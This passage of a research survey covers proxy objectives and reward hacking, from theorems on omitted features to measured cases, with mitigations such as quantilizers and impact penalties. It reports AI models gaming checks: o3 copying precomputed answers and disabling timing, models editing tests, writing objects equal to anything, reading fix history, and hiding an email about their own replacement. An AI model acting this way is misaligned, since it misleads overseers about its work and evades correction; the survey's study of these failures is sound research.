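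Neth therefore prefers a condition called Balance, based on the idea that in the best feasible states, at least one omitted feature is above its minimum. An agent that drives all the omitted features to their minimums can't end in one of those states. This reasoning applies to values with a lower limit, but it shows only that the agent misses the best outcome. The principal could still be better off than before.

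### Stopping early

Suppose the agent starts at *x* = 1 and *y* = 9, where the true value is 2.20. Raising *x* increases the true value until *x* reaches 5, then decreases it, back to 2.20 at *x* = 9. The principal is better off if the agent stops anywhere in between. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy call a result of this kind Goldilocks' Law in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026). In their model, the agent incurs a penalty for departing from simple policies that use no information about the environment or the designer's wishes. They prove that however little the designer communicates, some proxy combined with some amount of optimization does better on average than those simple policies, as long as the policies sometimes differ in quality. The proof doesn't identify the right amount, and finding it requires some way to measure the true value.

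The same researchers find that, without any limit on optimization, a safe objective may need an enormous amount of information. Their lower bound is *D*/*p* bits, where *p* is the highest average chance that a capable agent could bring about any one outcome. *D* measures the gap between the safety threshold and the value an agent would achieve by optimizing an objective unrelated to anyone's wishes. If the threshold is 0.5 and the unrelated objective achieves 0.01, *D* is about 2.33 bits. If *p* is one in a million, the designer must then supply at least 2.3 million bits.

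That is less than 300 kilobytes, a manageable amount, but Marklund and colleagues expect far larger numbers in practice. For a coding agent, an outcome is a whole history of prompts, data and logs. Describing one might take terabytes, and the designer might have to describe millions or billions of them because most would be unattainable. However, the theorem assumes that the designer's ratings of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one is good reveals nothing about another that is nearly identical. Marklund and colleagues also consider groups of outcomes with the same rating and argue that the bound can stay just as large, but leave a fuller treatment of generalisation to later work.

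### Proxies that include everything

Including every feature in the proxy doesn't solve the problem if the weights are wrong. In the two-feature example, an agent that maximises 99 ln *x* + ln *y* settles at *x* = 9.9 and *y* = 0.1, where the true value is −0.01.

In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) prove a general version for worlds in which every feature has limits. A state is efficient if no feature can rise without another falling. For any efficient state, there is a proxy that rises with every feature and still leads a powerful optimizer to that state. A restaurant agent that values both the number of meals and customer satisfaction could therefore end up serving as many meals as possible with no regard for satisfaction. Such an agent still ends in an efficient state, so the possible damage depends on how bad the worst efficient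 state is.

Cross and colleagues also show why a proxy that is usually accurate can fail. In their example, an agent controls two railway switches with four possible settings, which people value at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0. The last setting causes a crash. The agent's values match people's for the first three settings, but it gives the crash a value of 1 and so chooses it. In continuous worlds, a disastrous proxy exists however small an error rate the designers insist on, because the proxy can match people's values almost everywhere and still have a narrow spike at the worst state. They acknowledge that such a proxy isn't particularly natural, and they prove only that disastrous proxies exist, without estimating how likely training is to produce one.

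### When no improvement in the proxy can do harm

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines two rewards as hackable if some change of policy raises the expected score on one and lowers it on the other. If no such change exists for a proxy and the true reward, the pair is unhackable, and improving the proxy score can never reduce the true one. A designer might hope to find an unhackable proxy that is simpler than the true reward.

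Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that gives 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is unhackable as long as the robot simply picks a set of rooms. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone earns more proxy reward than cleaning the other two rooms but is worth less to the owner.

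Even the first proxy fails if the robot can choose its actions at random. A robot that cleans the attic and the kitchen scores 2 on the true reward and 1 on the proxy. A second robot that cleans the attic and the bedroom with probability 0.6, and otherwise does nothing, averages 1.2 on both. Switching from the first robot to the second raises the proxy but lowers the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues prove that when an agent may use any policy, including randomized ones, two rewards can be unhackable only if one of them is constant or both rank all policies identically. Unhackable means that no change of policy raises one reward while lowering the other. Expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each situation, so each reward has a fixed direction of improvement. If two rewards have different directions, some small change of policy raises one and lowers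 the other. Restricting the agent to policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy doesn't prevent this, because these policies still leave room for small changes in every direction.

Non-trivial unhackable proxies exist when the agent has a finite list of policies. Skalse and colleagues find one by gradually altering the true reward until two policies are about to swap places in the ranking. When the two tie, the altered reward no longer distinguishes them but has not yet reversed any preference. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that this result also requires that the policies' action frequencies not all lie on one straight line. Along a line, a reward that isn't constant either rises throughout or falls throughout, so two such rewards rank every pair of policies the same way or rank every pair in opposite ways.

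The same paper extends the impossibility result from rewards to world models, the simulations in which some agents plan. One policy can look better than another in an imperfect simulation but be worse in reality, and this is essentially unavoidable with large sets of policies. For world models, even a finite set of policies doesn't guarantee a safe approximation.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) offers a weaker guarantee. The repaired proxy is unhackable for only two policies, a reference policy and the policy that is best under that proxy. This doesn't cover the policies in between, but it covers the comparison a designer needs when deciding whether to replace the reference policy with the optimized one.

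Unhackability is a strict standard, so a hackable proxy doesn't always lead to harm. The definition also counts behaviour that scores badly on the proxy but well on the true reward, which an optimizer is unlikely to find. As Skalse and colleagues put it, an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way. Their theorem therefore rules out a guarantee for most proxies, but experiments must measure how often optimizers exploit the gaps.

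### Remedies within the model

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer three remedies. The first is to hold every omitted feature constant, much as a frame does in the refinement calculus. If the proxy measures the true value when those features are fixed, any gain in the proxy is also a gain in the true value. For example, an agent that starts at *x* = 2 and *y* = 3 and must keep *y* fixed can raise *x* to 7, which raises the true value from 1.79 to 3.04. But an agent that starts at *x* = 3 and *y* = 7 has already used the whole budget and can't improve, although *x* = 5 and *y* = 5 would give a higher true value. Holding omitted features constant is also hard when nobody has a full list of them. Impact penalties, which penalize an agent for its side effects, are meant to approximate this remedy without such a list.

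Another remedy is to let the principal replace the proxy at regular intervals. This fails with a wasteful agent, which might destroy a large amount of *y* for a tiny gain in *x*, so the principal's only safe move is to switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient agent, one that reduces an omitted feature only to spend the resource on the proxy. The principal then chooses the features for which a unit of resource currently adds the most value. At *x* = 1 and *y* = 9, more *x* is worth 1 per unit and more *y* only 0.11, so the proxy should be *x*. At *x* = 5 and *y* = 5, the two are worth the same, and the principal should stop the agent. If the principal checks only after *x* has reached 9.9, it is too late to prevent the loss of *y*, so the agent must not change the world faster than the principal can respond. The agent must also not prevent the principal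 from changing the proxy.

With three or more features, the principal can combine the two remedies. At each step, the proxy covers only the features with the highest and lowest value per unit of resource, and the agent holds everything else constant. This process converges on the best feasible state if the functions for true value and resource use meet certain conditions, including that returns do not rise.

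These results require the principal to know which feature currently matters most, which is demanding for someone who has already left something out of the objective. The traveller had not thought of the colleague's booking and so would not have put it in the proxy. Regular updates would help only if the traveller noticed the harm to the colleague while it was still small, but the agent cancels the booking in a single step.

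Marklund and colleagues also recommend updating the proxy over time. They suggest the agent could ask the designer about outcomes it is unsure of, so the designer wouldn't have to notice every problem alone.

### Fitting motives too closely or too loosely

So far the agent has pursued exactly the objective it was given, but training can also leave an agent with motives that match its reward only roughly. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes (2025) argues that both a close fit and a loose one are dangerous. Byrnes considers a hypothetical AI that learns somewhat as a brain does, with one process that builds its picture of the world and another that adjusts its desires to match its reward. The longer the second process runs, the more closely the desires fit the reward, including its mistakes. For instance, if the reward counts positive feedback from people, the agent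 could come to want to force people to give that feedback.

Byrnes thinks that ceasing to adjust the agent's desires at a fixed time is too crude a fix, because the agent may learn the wrong desire first. An agent penalized when people catch it misleading them may learn "don't get caught" before "don't mislead", since people's annoyance follows directly from catching it. This is like starting the two-feature example at *x* = 7, where every further increase in *x* lowers the true value, so no later stopping time helps.

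A more promising approach is to pause the adjustment only in certain situations. People learn compassion from those around them, and most don't unlearn it when they could harm someone far away without getting caught. Byrnes suggests that the brain updates some social reactions only when other people are present. A designer might copy this, though Byrnes has no plan for how.

Stopping the adjustment too soon causes different problems. The agent's final desires may depend on accidents, such as which experiences came first. More seriously, an agent that wants something like "human flourishing" will eventually face situations unlike any it has learned from, where parts of that idea conflict. A person would keep consulting their own moral reactions. Byrnes expects that an AI without such reactions could extend the concept in ways people would find blatantly wrong.

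One reader of the essay replied that Claude models already reason well about fairly unusual cases, using moral intuitions acquired in training, and that people also learn much of their morality from culture. Byrnes considers most such cases familiar, because the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it. Byrnes also concedes that there is no crisp argument for expecting blatant failure, and that some researchers expect gradual drift or a future that is merely less good than it could have been.

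## Measured cases of optimizers using the gaps

The theorems about omitted features show that an optimizer can do damage through whatever its objective leaves out. They don't show how often real systems use such gaps, or how much it helps to tell them not to. Experiments with language models provide some figures, and C compilers provide an older case in which the gap was deliberate.

### A program that returns zero

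Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. The programmer writes preconditions and postconditions, and the verifier tries to prove that the code meets them for every input. Dafny is attractive for training language models because the verifier can score a program without a human judge.

In his MIT master's thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a fairly small model (Qwen2.5-7B) in this way. Tan used 618 programming puzzles for training and another 265 to measure progress. Each prompt contained an English description of the puzzle, a formal specification and an empty program for the model to fill in.

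The model wrote eight programs for each training puzzle. A program earned 1 point if Dafny verified it, 0.1 if it compiled but failed verification, and nothing otherwise. Training then made the higher-scoring programs more likely. Tan had anticipated some forms of cheating, so a program also earned nothing if it changed the specification's conditions or used a command that bypasses the verifier.

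The average score on the 265 validation puzzles rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581, then fell to 0.539 by the end of training. Because the scoring gives partial credit, Dafny must have verified between 53% and 58% of the programs at the peak.

Tan then read what the model had written for five of these puzzles. In one, Cowbell Packing, the formal specification required only that the result be zero or more. The model's program set the result to 0 and did nothing else. Dafny correctly accepted the program because it satisfied that specification. The prompt described the real puzzle, but that description did not affect the score. Tan calls this specification hacking, which means satisfying a weak formal specification without doing the intended task.

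In other puzzles, the specification contained the answer. One asked for the remaining area of a farm. Its specification defined a function that computes *ab* − *a* − *b* + 1 and required the result to equal that function's value, so the model called the function. Tan treats this as hacking too. Unlike the useless cowbell program, the farm program returns the area the specification defines, but it undermines training because the model earns full marks without working anything out.

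Neither program triggered the checks against cheating, because neither changed the specification or bypassed the verifier. The partial credit had a similar but milder effect, pushing the model towards standard templates that compiled but proved nothing.

Tan inspected only five of the 265 puzzles, which is enough to show that specification hacking happened but not how often. Nobody knows how much of the rise to 0.581 came from the hacking.

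### Training on better specifications

Tan then cleaned up the tasks by having Claude Opus 4.5 rate 2,334 Dafny tasks for difficulty, for how well the specification matched the English description, and for how much of the answer the specification gave away. Of these, 1,149 passed. Among the 677 tasks from APPS, the collection used in the first experiment, 29% passed, compared with 58% of the rest. The APPS specifications were probably worse than average, but the filter also removed tasks for being too easy, so the 71% that failed were not all exploitable.

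On the filtered tasks, the same kind of training raised the score from 0.003 to a peak of 0.247, after which it fell to 0.097. This peak isn't directly comparable with the first run's 0.581, because the second run also drew on a wider range of sources, left out easy tasks and required a different output format. The difference between the two scores therefore can't be used to measure how much of the first came from hacking.

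Better specifications also made learning harder. This training method compares programs written for the same task, so it learns nothing when all of them succeed or all of them fail. If each program succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that a group of *K* programs contains both successes and failures is

1 − *p*^*K* − (1 − *p*)^*K*

With eight programs, this is about 99% when *p* is 50% but under 8% when *p* is 1%. Weak specifications had given the model many easy successes to learn from.

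A later experiment used a larger model and allowed four attempts at each task, showing the model the verifier's error messages between attempts. After training, the model solved 31.1% of the held-out tasks within four attempts, up from 5.4%. It had learned to write better first drafts more than to repair bad ones. In the validation runs that Tan logged, 87 of the 90 successes came on the first attempt.

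### When the model writes the specification

*Re:Form* (Yan, Che and colleagues, 2025) reversed the task by giving models a finished program and having them write its specification. Dafny then checked whether the program met the specification. A model rewarded for passing this check can write conditions so weak that any program would meet them. Some specifications stated that −1.111 equals −1.111, or ended a condition with "or true".

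To discourage this, Yan and colleagues added a reward for specifications at least as strong as a reference version, which a Claude model had written. This essentially tests whether the new specification refines the reference. The table shows the results for a model with 3 billion parameters.

| Training | Verified (%) | At least as strong as the reference (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples only | 48.0 | 26.6 |
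| Plus reward for passing the verifier | 85.2 | 30.7 |
| Plus reward for strength as well | 75.0 | 44.7 |

Rewarding only the verifier's approval raised the pass rate by 37 percentage points but the share of strong specifications by only 4. The pass rate alone would have made the second model look like the best of the three.

Yan and colleagues also examined 115 failures of a 3-billion-parameter model. The specification was too weak in 60 cases, Dafny couldn't verify it in 51, and it was trivial in only 4. They conclude that the model's main problem is difficulty writing strong specifications, not cheating. That seems right for this model, but the model had already trained with the reward for strength, which discouraged trivial specifications. The four cases therefore don't show what a model would do if it were rewarded only for passing verification. The 60 weak specifications are also ambiguous,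 since the model may have lacked the skill to write stronger ones.

In Tan's experiment the specifications were fixed and the model found the weak ones, whereas in *Re:Form* the model could create gaps itself because it wrote the specifications it was tested against.

Developers who use AI agents to write both code and specifications have tried to limit this. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) freezes each specification after a human reviews it and uses software to block the coding agents from editing it. Philipp notes that this protects a specification's integrity but not its correctness, since people can freeze a wrong specification too. *Specula* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) instead applies two checks to an agent's model of a software system. The model must allow everything the real system was seen to do, but must not allow states that break the system's rules. An agent that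 loosens the model to pass the first check is more likely to fail the second.

### Compilers and undefined behaviour

Compilers, which translate programs into machine instructions, have used a deliberate gap in the C language standard for decades. The standard leaves the result of some operations undefined, such as reading memory through a null pointer (an address that refers to nothing) or adding two signed whole numbers whose sum is too large to store. This freedom helps C run efficiently on very different machines. If a program performs one of these operations, the standard places no requirements on what happens next, just as a specification statement guarantees nothing when its precondition is false.

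To make programs faster, a compiler may assume that undefined operations never happen and delete any code that would matter only if they did.

In 2009 this turned out to have removed a safety check from the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. A driver for virtual network devices did three things in order:

1. It read a value through a pointer.
2. It tested whether the pointer was null and, if so, stopped with an error.
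3. It carried on with the value it had read.

The programmer had mistakenly made the code read through the pointer before testing whether it was null. Reading through a null pointer is undefined, so the compiler, GCC, could assume that the pointer was not null. On that assumption the test could never succeed, so GCC deleted it. Normally a null pointer would have crashed the kernel at the read. But an attacker who managed to place data at address zero could make the read succeed, and without the test, the kernel went on to use the attacker's data. A published exploit used this to take full control of the machine.

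The kernel's developers corrected the order and began building the kernel with an option that makes GCC keep such tests. Another option gives overflowing sums a defined result. GCC and Clang, another widely used compiler, can also add checks that report undefined operations while a program runs, but these only detect operations that occur on the inputs tested. Newer languages leave less behaviour undefined. Rust confines undefined behaviour to code that the programmer has marked "unsafe". The 2026 version of C++ reclassifies most reads of uninitialised variables as errors with a defined outcome, so a compiler can no longer treat them as impossible. Each of these changes reduces the compiler's freedom, sometimes making programs slower.

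### Frontier models and loose tests

The most capable language models also exploit weak scoring. Researchers usually call this reward hacking, a broader term than specification hacking because it includes breaking explicit rules. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes cases from the organisation's tests of AI systems on long technical tasks. In one, OpenAI's o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. The scoring software had already computed the correct answer for comparison. o3's program found that answer in the running software and returned it. It also disabled part of the timing so that it seemed to take almost no time.

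METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, its large collection of software tasks. Reward hacking was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and o3 did it in every run of one task. METR suggests the rate may have been higher on RE-Bench because models could see the whole scoring function, though those tasks were also harder and used different supporting software.

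Misunderstanding doesn't explain all of these cases. METR asked o3 ten times whether one of its plans followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. METR knows of only one human tester who cheated in a similar way, even though testers earned more for higher scores. The testers had easier ways to cheat, however, such as starting the clock late.

It isn't always clear what counts as an exploit. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by changing the tests in existing coding tasks to contradict the written description. In one task, the correct answer is 2 but the altered test requires 3. The instructions give the description priority and forbid changing the tests, so a model can pass only by disobeying them.

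When one test in each task was altered, GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks from SWE-bench, which involve real software projects, but only 2.9% of those from LiveCodeBench, which are short puzzles. Some models edited the tests. Others left them unchanged and wrote a number type that counts as equal to anything, or a function whose output depends on how many times the test has called it.

Exploits also occur outside coding tasks. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) uses eight settings, five of which involve no coding. In one, a customer-service agent must send every customer a link for rating the conversation, but can improve its ratings by not sending it to angry customers. In another, an agent marks emails "read" or "ignore", and one email suggests replacing the agent with a better one. Every model exploited most of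 the settings at least some of the time.

Some exploits are hard to identify from a single decision. In the email setting, the agent is allowed to mark any message "ignore", so the researchers had to compare how often a model hid the message about its own replacement with how often it hid a similar one about replacing a different assistant.

They also compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. Exploits were 32% to 170% more common afterwards. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings but 43% in the others, perhaps because much of this training uses coding tasks. Part of the increase may reflect greater ability, since some of the earlier models couldn't get far enough in the harder settings to cheat.

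In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained heavily by reinforcement learning. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that the related DeepSeek-V3 had a rate of only 0.6% on the same benchmark. It also warns against pooling such rates into one figure, because they depend on the task and setup.

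### What clearer instructions change

METR found that telling o3 to solve the task in the intended way, or not to cheat, made almost no difference. A one-week project published by BlueDot, which trains people in AI safety, repeated the test on a small scale. Clearer rules again had no effect, but a threat of disqualification did. Zhong and colleagues found larger effects, which varied greatly between tasks and models.

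| Model and task | Change | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, RE-Bench (BlueDot) | Threat of disqualification | 10 of 10 runs | 3 of 10 runs |
| GPT-5, LiveCodeBench (Zhong and colleagues) | Strictest instructions | 92% | 1% |
| o3, LiveCodeBench | Strictest instructions | over 85% | 33% |
| GPT-5, SWE-bench | Strictest instructions | 66% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, SWE-bench | Strictest instructions | 55% | 50% |
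| GPT-5, SWE-bench | Option to hand over to a human | 54% | 9% |
| o3, SWE-bench | Option to hand over to a human | 49% | 12% |

All of the instructions that Zhong and colleagues compared on LiveCodeBench forbade changing the tests. The strictest also told the model to stop and explain if it found a flawed test, which gave it something acceptable to do when it couldn't succeed honestly. The option to hand over to a human did the same. It cut cheating on SWE-bench far more than strict wording had, although it helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1.

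Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues likewise found that explicit prohibitions and a way to give up both reduced exploits substantially without eliminating them.

### The newest models

Recent figures rise steeply and then fall. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) examined 3,810 successful runs on five benchmarks. Language models judged whether each run had deliberately taken a shortcut to pass. To check these judgments, two of the researchers classified 39 runs by hand. They agreed on 31, and the models' verdicts matched theirs on all 31.

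On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software repair tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 took such shortcuts on 24% of the tasks it passed, and Claude Fable 5 on 73%. The rate fell to 11% for Fable 5.1. Among OpenAI's models, the rate rose from 2% for GPT-5.1 to 68% for GPT-5.6-Sol, then fell to 0% for GPT-6 Astra.

Luo and colleagues don't attribute the fall in shortcuts to better alignment, because access to the project's version history and the internet may have varied between runs. The main shortcut was to read that history, which still contained the official fix. The later models also passed fewer tasks, but this explains little of the change. On the 36 tasks in the Fable 5.1 comparison, Fable 5 took a shortcut on 24 and Fable 5.1 on 4.

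Reading the history is also less clearly cheating than rewriting a test, since a programmer at work would be expected to look there. It counts as cheating here because the benchmark is supposed to measure whether the model can find the fix itself.

A low cheating rate can also mean that a task gives agents no way to cheat. In *Open-Endedness Bench* (October 2026), no agent cheated on AIME 2025, a set of competition math problems, but most runs on another task showed signs of cheating. The models also cheated in different ways. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 mostly looked up which test questions had been answered incorrectly and wrote training data to cover them. The GPT models cheated less often, usually by repeating the same training with different random starting points and keeping the best score.

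### Permitted and forbidden exploits

These cases differ in where the gap came from, what pushed the optimizer towards it and whether the exploit broke a rule.

| Case | Origin of the gap | Pressure | Status of the exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny program that returns 0 | Oversight | Reward for passing the verifier | Permitted |
| Specification that is always true | Model wrote the specification | Reward for passing the verifier | Permitted |
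| Deleted null check | Deliberate | Compiler rules designed for speed | Permitted |
| Passing a contradictory test | Planted by researchers | Earlier training, plus feedback on failed attempts | Forbidden |
| Copying a fix from the history | Oversight | Earlier training | Contrary to the task's purpose |

In each case the shortcut ranked at least as high as the intended behaviour under the score or the compiler's rules, whether or not someone had left the gap on purpose. The pressure towards the shortcut differed between cases. Tan's model trained on the verifier's verdicts over about 200,000 calls, whereas o3 received no reward during METR's tests, so METR regards its cheating as a habit from training. A compiler doesn't learn, because engineers write the rules it uses to delete code.

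The remedy depends on whether the specification permitted the exploit. The robot that parked in the maze and the program that returned 0 both met their specifications, so stricter enforcement would not have stopped them, and someone had to change the specification or the objective. The customer-service agents that ContrAgent's contracts detected breaking procedure, like the models in *ImpossibleBench*, broke written rules that did not affect their scores, and software can enforce such rules.

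Zhong and colleagues found that hiding the tests nearly eliminated cheating but also lowered honest performance. Making the tests read-only preserved honest performance and stopped models from editing them, but did not stop models from writing code that recognised the tests.

Repairs like this need to be tested with new attempts. Luo and colleagues blocked the command that had revealed a hidden solution in one task, and the original exploit no longer worked when they replayed it. But a readable copy of the hidden test remained elsewhere, and one of seven new attempts found it. After they removed the copy, none of the further attempts reached the hidden material, and one solved the task honestly. METR also prefers repairing the scoring software to punishing the model, because a model punished whenever a monitor catches it may learn to cheat in ways the monitor misses.

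## Rules for choosing among permitted actions

Closing gaps in a specification one at a time still leaves the agent with a choice of permitted actions, so it needs a second rule to choose among them. One such rule is "take the cheapest", which leads to itinerary E. Researchers have proposed gentler rules, which differ mainly in what someone must know before using them.

### Quantilizers

Satisficing means accepting any option that reaches a set threshold. A traveller who is content with any fare up to 450 euros would accept C, D or E. But this rule doesn't determine which of the three to choose, so it is another partial specification.

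Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a more definite rule, the quantilizer, in a 2016 workshop paper. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced it, describes a quantilizer as a compromise between a human and a maximizer. It works as follows:

1. Start from a base distribution, which gives the probability that somebody trusted, such as a human clerk, would take each action.
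2. Rank the actions by the proxy objective.
3. Keep the best-ranked actions until their probabilities add up to a chosen fraction *q*, counting only part of the last one if necessary.
4. Choose at random among the kept actions, in proportion to the probability kept for each.

With *q* = 1 the agent copies the clerk, and with a very small *q* it takes the best-ranked action the clerk might ever take.

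The rule limits expected harm even if nobody has said what the harm is. Let *b*(*a*) be the base probability of action *a*, *P*(*a*) the quantilizer's probability of taking it, and *h*(*a*) its harm, which can't be negative. Step 3 keeps at most *b*(*a*) of each action, and step 4 divides what it keeps by *q*, so *P*(*a*) ≤ *b*(*a*)/*q*. Multiplying by *h*(*a*) and adding up over all actions gives

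Σ *P*(*a*)*h*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) Σ *b*(*a*)*h*(*a*)

The agent's expected harm is therefore at most the clerk's expected harm divided by *q*. Taylor also showed that no other rule with this limit achieves a higher expected score. Giving any action a probability above *b*(*a*)/*q* would break the limit if all the harm came from that action, so the best rule gives the top-ranked actions exactly that probability.

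Suppose a clerk given the traveller's two rules would book A with probability 0.33, B with 0.33, C with 0.20, D with 0.13 and E with 0.01. The clerk's expected harm is 0.20 × 1 + 0.13 × 2 + 0.01 × 20 = 0.66. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 that ranks by price keeps all of E's 0.01 and 0.09 of D's 0.13. So it books E 10% of the time and D 90% of the time, for an expected harm of 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 2 = 3.8.

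| *q* | Mean price (euros) | Expected harm | Limit on expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the clerk) | 506 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 0.5 | 452 | 1.32 | 1.32 |
| 0.2 | 399 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| 0.1 | 372 | 3.8 | 6.6 |
| 0.01 | 210 | 20 | 66 |

At *q* = 0.01 the agent always books E, like the pure price-minimiser. At *q* = 0.1 it saves 134 euros compared with the clerk and causes about a fifth of the price-minimiser's harm. This is still nearly six times the clerk's harm, and more than half of the agent's harm comes from a booking the clerk would make once in a hundred trips.

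These results depend on the clerk's base distribution. If the base distribution instead gives all five itineraries the same probability, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.4 books D and E equally often. Its expected harm is 11, just under the limit of 4.6 / 0.4 = 11.5. The mathematics holds for both base distributions, but only the clerk's contains information about what to avoid.

### When the limit helps less

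The limit applies to a single decision. If the agent quantilizes each trip separately with *q* = 0.1, each booking can be up to 10 times as likely as under the base distribution, but a pair of bookings can be up to 100 times as likely. This doesn't matter if the harms add up. But suppose the airline bans the whole company the second time a colleague's booking is cancelled. Over two trips, the clerk would cause a ban once in 10,000 times, and the quantilizer once in 100. The agent could instead quantilize over sequences of trips, but the traveller would then need a base distribution for sequences.

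MIRI also reports that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad results. Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, made this more precise by splitting an action's true value into the proxy score and a hidden part that the proxy misses. The base distribution must be adequate, meaning the hidden part averages at least −*k* under it. If the hidden part is never positive, the quantilizer's expected true value is at least its expected proxy score minus *k*/*q*, and no other rule has a better guarantee.

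This guarantee fails if the hidden part can be hugely positive. A clerk's rare triumphs may balance the clerk's rare disasters, and a quantilizer might keep the disasters but drop the triumphs. Carey proves that when the hidden part has no limit in either direction, only copying the base distribution guarantees anything.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately poor proxies. Agents trained to maximise the proxy exploited it each time. A car rewarded for being far to the right stayed on a hill instead of driving to the finish, a hopping robot rewarded for leaning forward fell over, and a pinball player trapped the ball between two bumpers. The quantilizers, which learned from recorded human play, outperformed these agents on all three tasks. However, they clearly outperformed plain imitation of the humans only on the hopping task, with *q* = 0.01, and did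 somewhat worse than imitation on the other two. The guarantee covered only pinball, and a learned quantilizer can fall short of it because it only approximates the ideal one.

Best-of-*N* sampling, a common way of using language models, comes close to quantilizing. The language model writes *N* answers, and a reward model trained to score answers picks one. An answer can be picked only if it is among the *N*, so its probability of being picked is at most *N* times its base probability. Best-of-10 therefore has the same limit on harm as *q* = 0.1. If the booking agent drew ten itineraries from the clerk's distribution and took the cheapest, its expected harm would be about 3.5 and the mean price about 387 euros.

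The limit loosens as *N* grows. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) explains that a reward model may be accurate only on typical answers, while the highest-scoring answer in a large sample can be far from typical. An earlier remedy keeps the choice close to the base distribution. *From Curiosity to Caution* instead lowers the scores of answers whose quality is uncertain.

### Agents that aim for a range

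A quantilizer still prefers high scores to low ones. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer, Heitzig and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent with nothing to maximise. The user chooses some measurable quantities and an aspiration, which is a set of acceptable values for their expected totals. In one of the paper's examples, the aspiration is to buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, for at most one euro each. When several actions would fulfil the aspiration, the agent can use other criteria, such as safety, to choose among them.

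On a task with several steps, the agent has to pass its target from one step to the next while keeping it achievable. Suppose it has just paid 200 euros for a train ticket, still needs a hotel, and wants the expected total for the trip to be between 360 and 390 euros. There is an even chance of a trade fair in the city. Hotels cost 150 to 350 euros if there is a fair and 50 to 150 euros if there isn't.

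1. The agent works out which expected totals are still possible. The lowest is 200 + (150 + 50)/2 = 300 and the highest is 200 + (350 + 150)/2 = 450.
2. The middle of its target, 375, is halfway between these.
3. It therefore aims for the halfway point in each case, which is 250 euros if there is a fair and 100 if not.
4. It puts a range as wide as the original around each point, giving 235 to 265 with a fair and 85 to 115 without. If a range didn't fit within the possible prices, the agent would shrink it.

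Averaging the two ranges and adding the 200 euros gives 360 to 390 again, so the agent meets its original target if it meets the new one.

Suppose there is a fair, and the safety criteria favour a hotel at 300 euros, which is above the range. The agent can still choose it some of the time if it chooses a cheaper hotel the rest of the time. If the cheaper one costs 200 euros, the agent can book the 300-euro hotel with probability 0.65, because the expected price is then 0.65 × 300 + 0.35 × 200 = 265 euros, which is within the range. With several quantities, the ranges become shapes in several dimensions, but the agent shifts, shrinks and mixes them in much the same way.

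Dima and colleagues prove that this method fulfils any aspiration that is possible at the outset. The proof assumes a correct model of a finite world that never returns to an earlier state. The guarantee covers only averages. If the traveller asks for an expected fare of 440 to 460 euros, the agent could always book C, or it could book E 35% of the time and A otherwise. The mean fare would then be 450.50 euros and the expected harm 7.

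The safety criteria are meant to prevent this. One measures how unpredictable the agent could make the world from its next state, whether by malfunction or on purpose. Another measures how far the agent departs from a default policy, perhaps one learned from people. Dima and colleagues advise against fully optimizing any of these criteria, because doing so would bring back the problem they want to avoid. They prefer that the agent choose at random, with safer-looking actions given a higher probability, because a random adequate action is very unlikely to be particularly harmful. That holds when harmful actions are rare, but in the travel example one in five permitted itineraries is harmful.

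### Paying for side effects

An impact penalty permits every change, unlike a frame, which forbids any change outside a list. It reduces the agent's usual reward by *β* × *d*, where *d* measures how far the world has moved from some baseline state and *β* sets how heavily that distance is penalized.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measured this by what the agent can no longer bring about. Let *R*(*x*; *y*) be how easily the agent can get from state *x* to state *y*, from 0 (impossible) to 1. If *s* is the current state, *s*′ the baseline and |*S*| the number of states, the penalty is

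*d*(*s*; *s*′) = (1/|*S*|) Σ_*y* max(*R*(*s*′; *y*) − *R*(*s*; *y*), 0)

This is the average loss of reachability over all states *y*. Suppose there are ten states, all fully reachable from the baseline, and the colleague gets to travel in four of them. If booking E makes those four permanently unreachable, the penalty is 4/10 = 0.4. If booking D makes no state less reachable and the reward is the money saved, E's reward is 180 euros higher than D's, so *β* must be more than 180/0.4 = 450 for the agent to prefer D.

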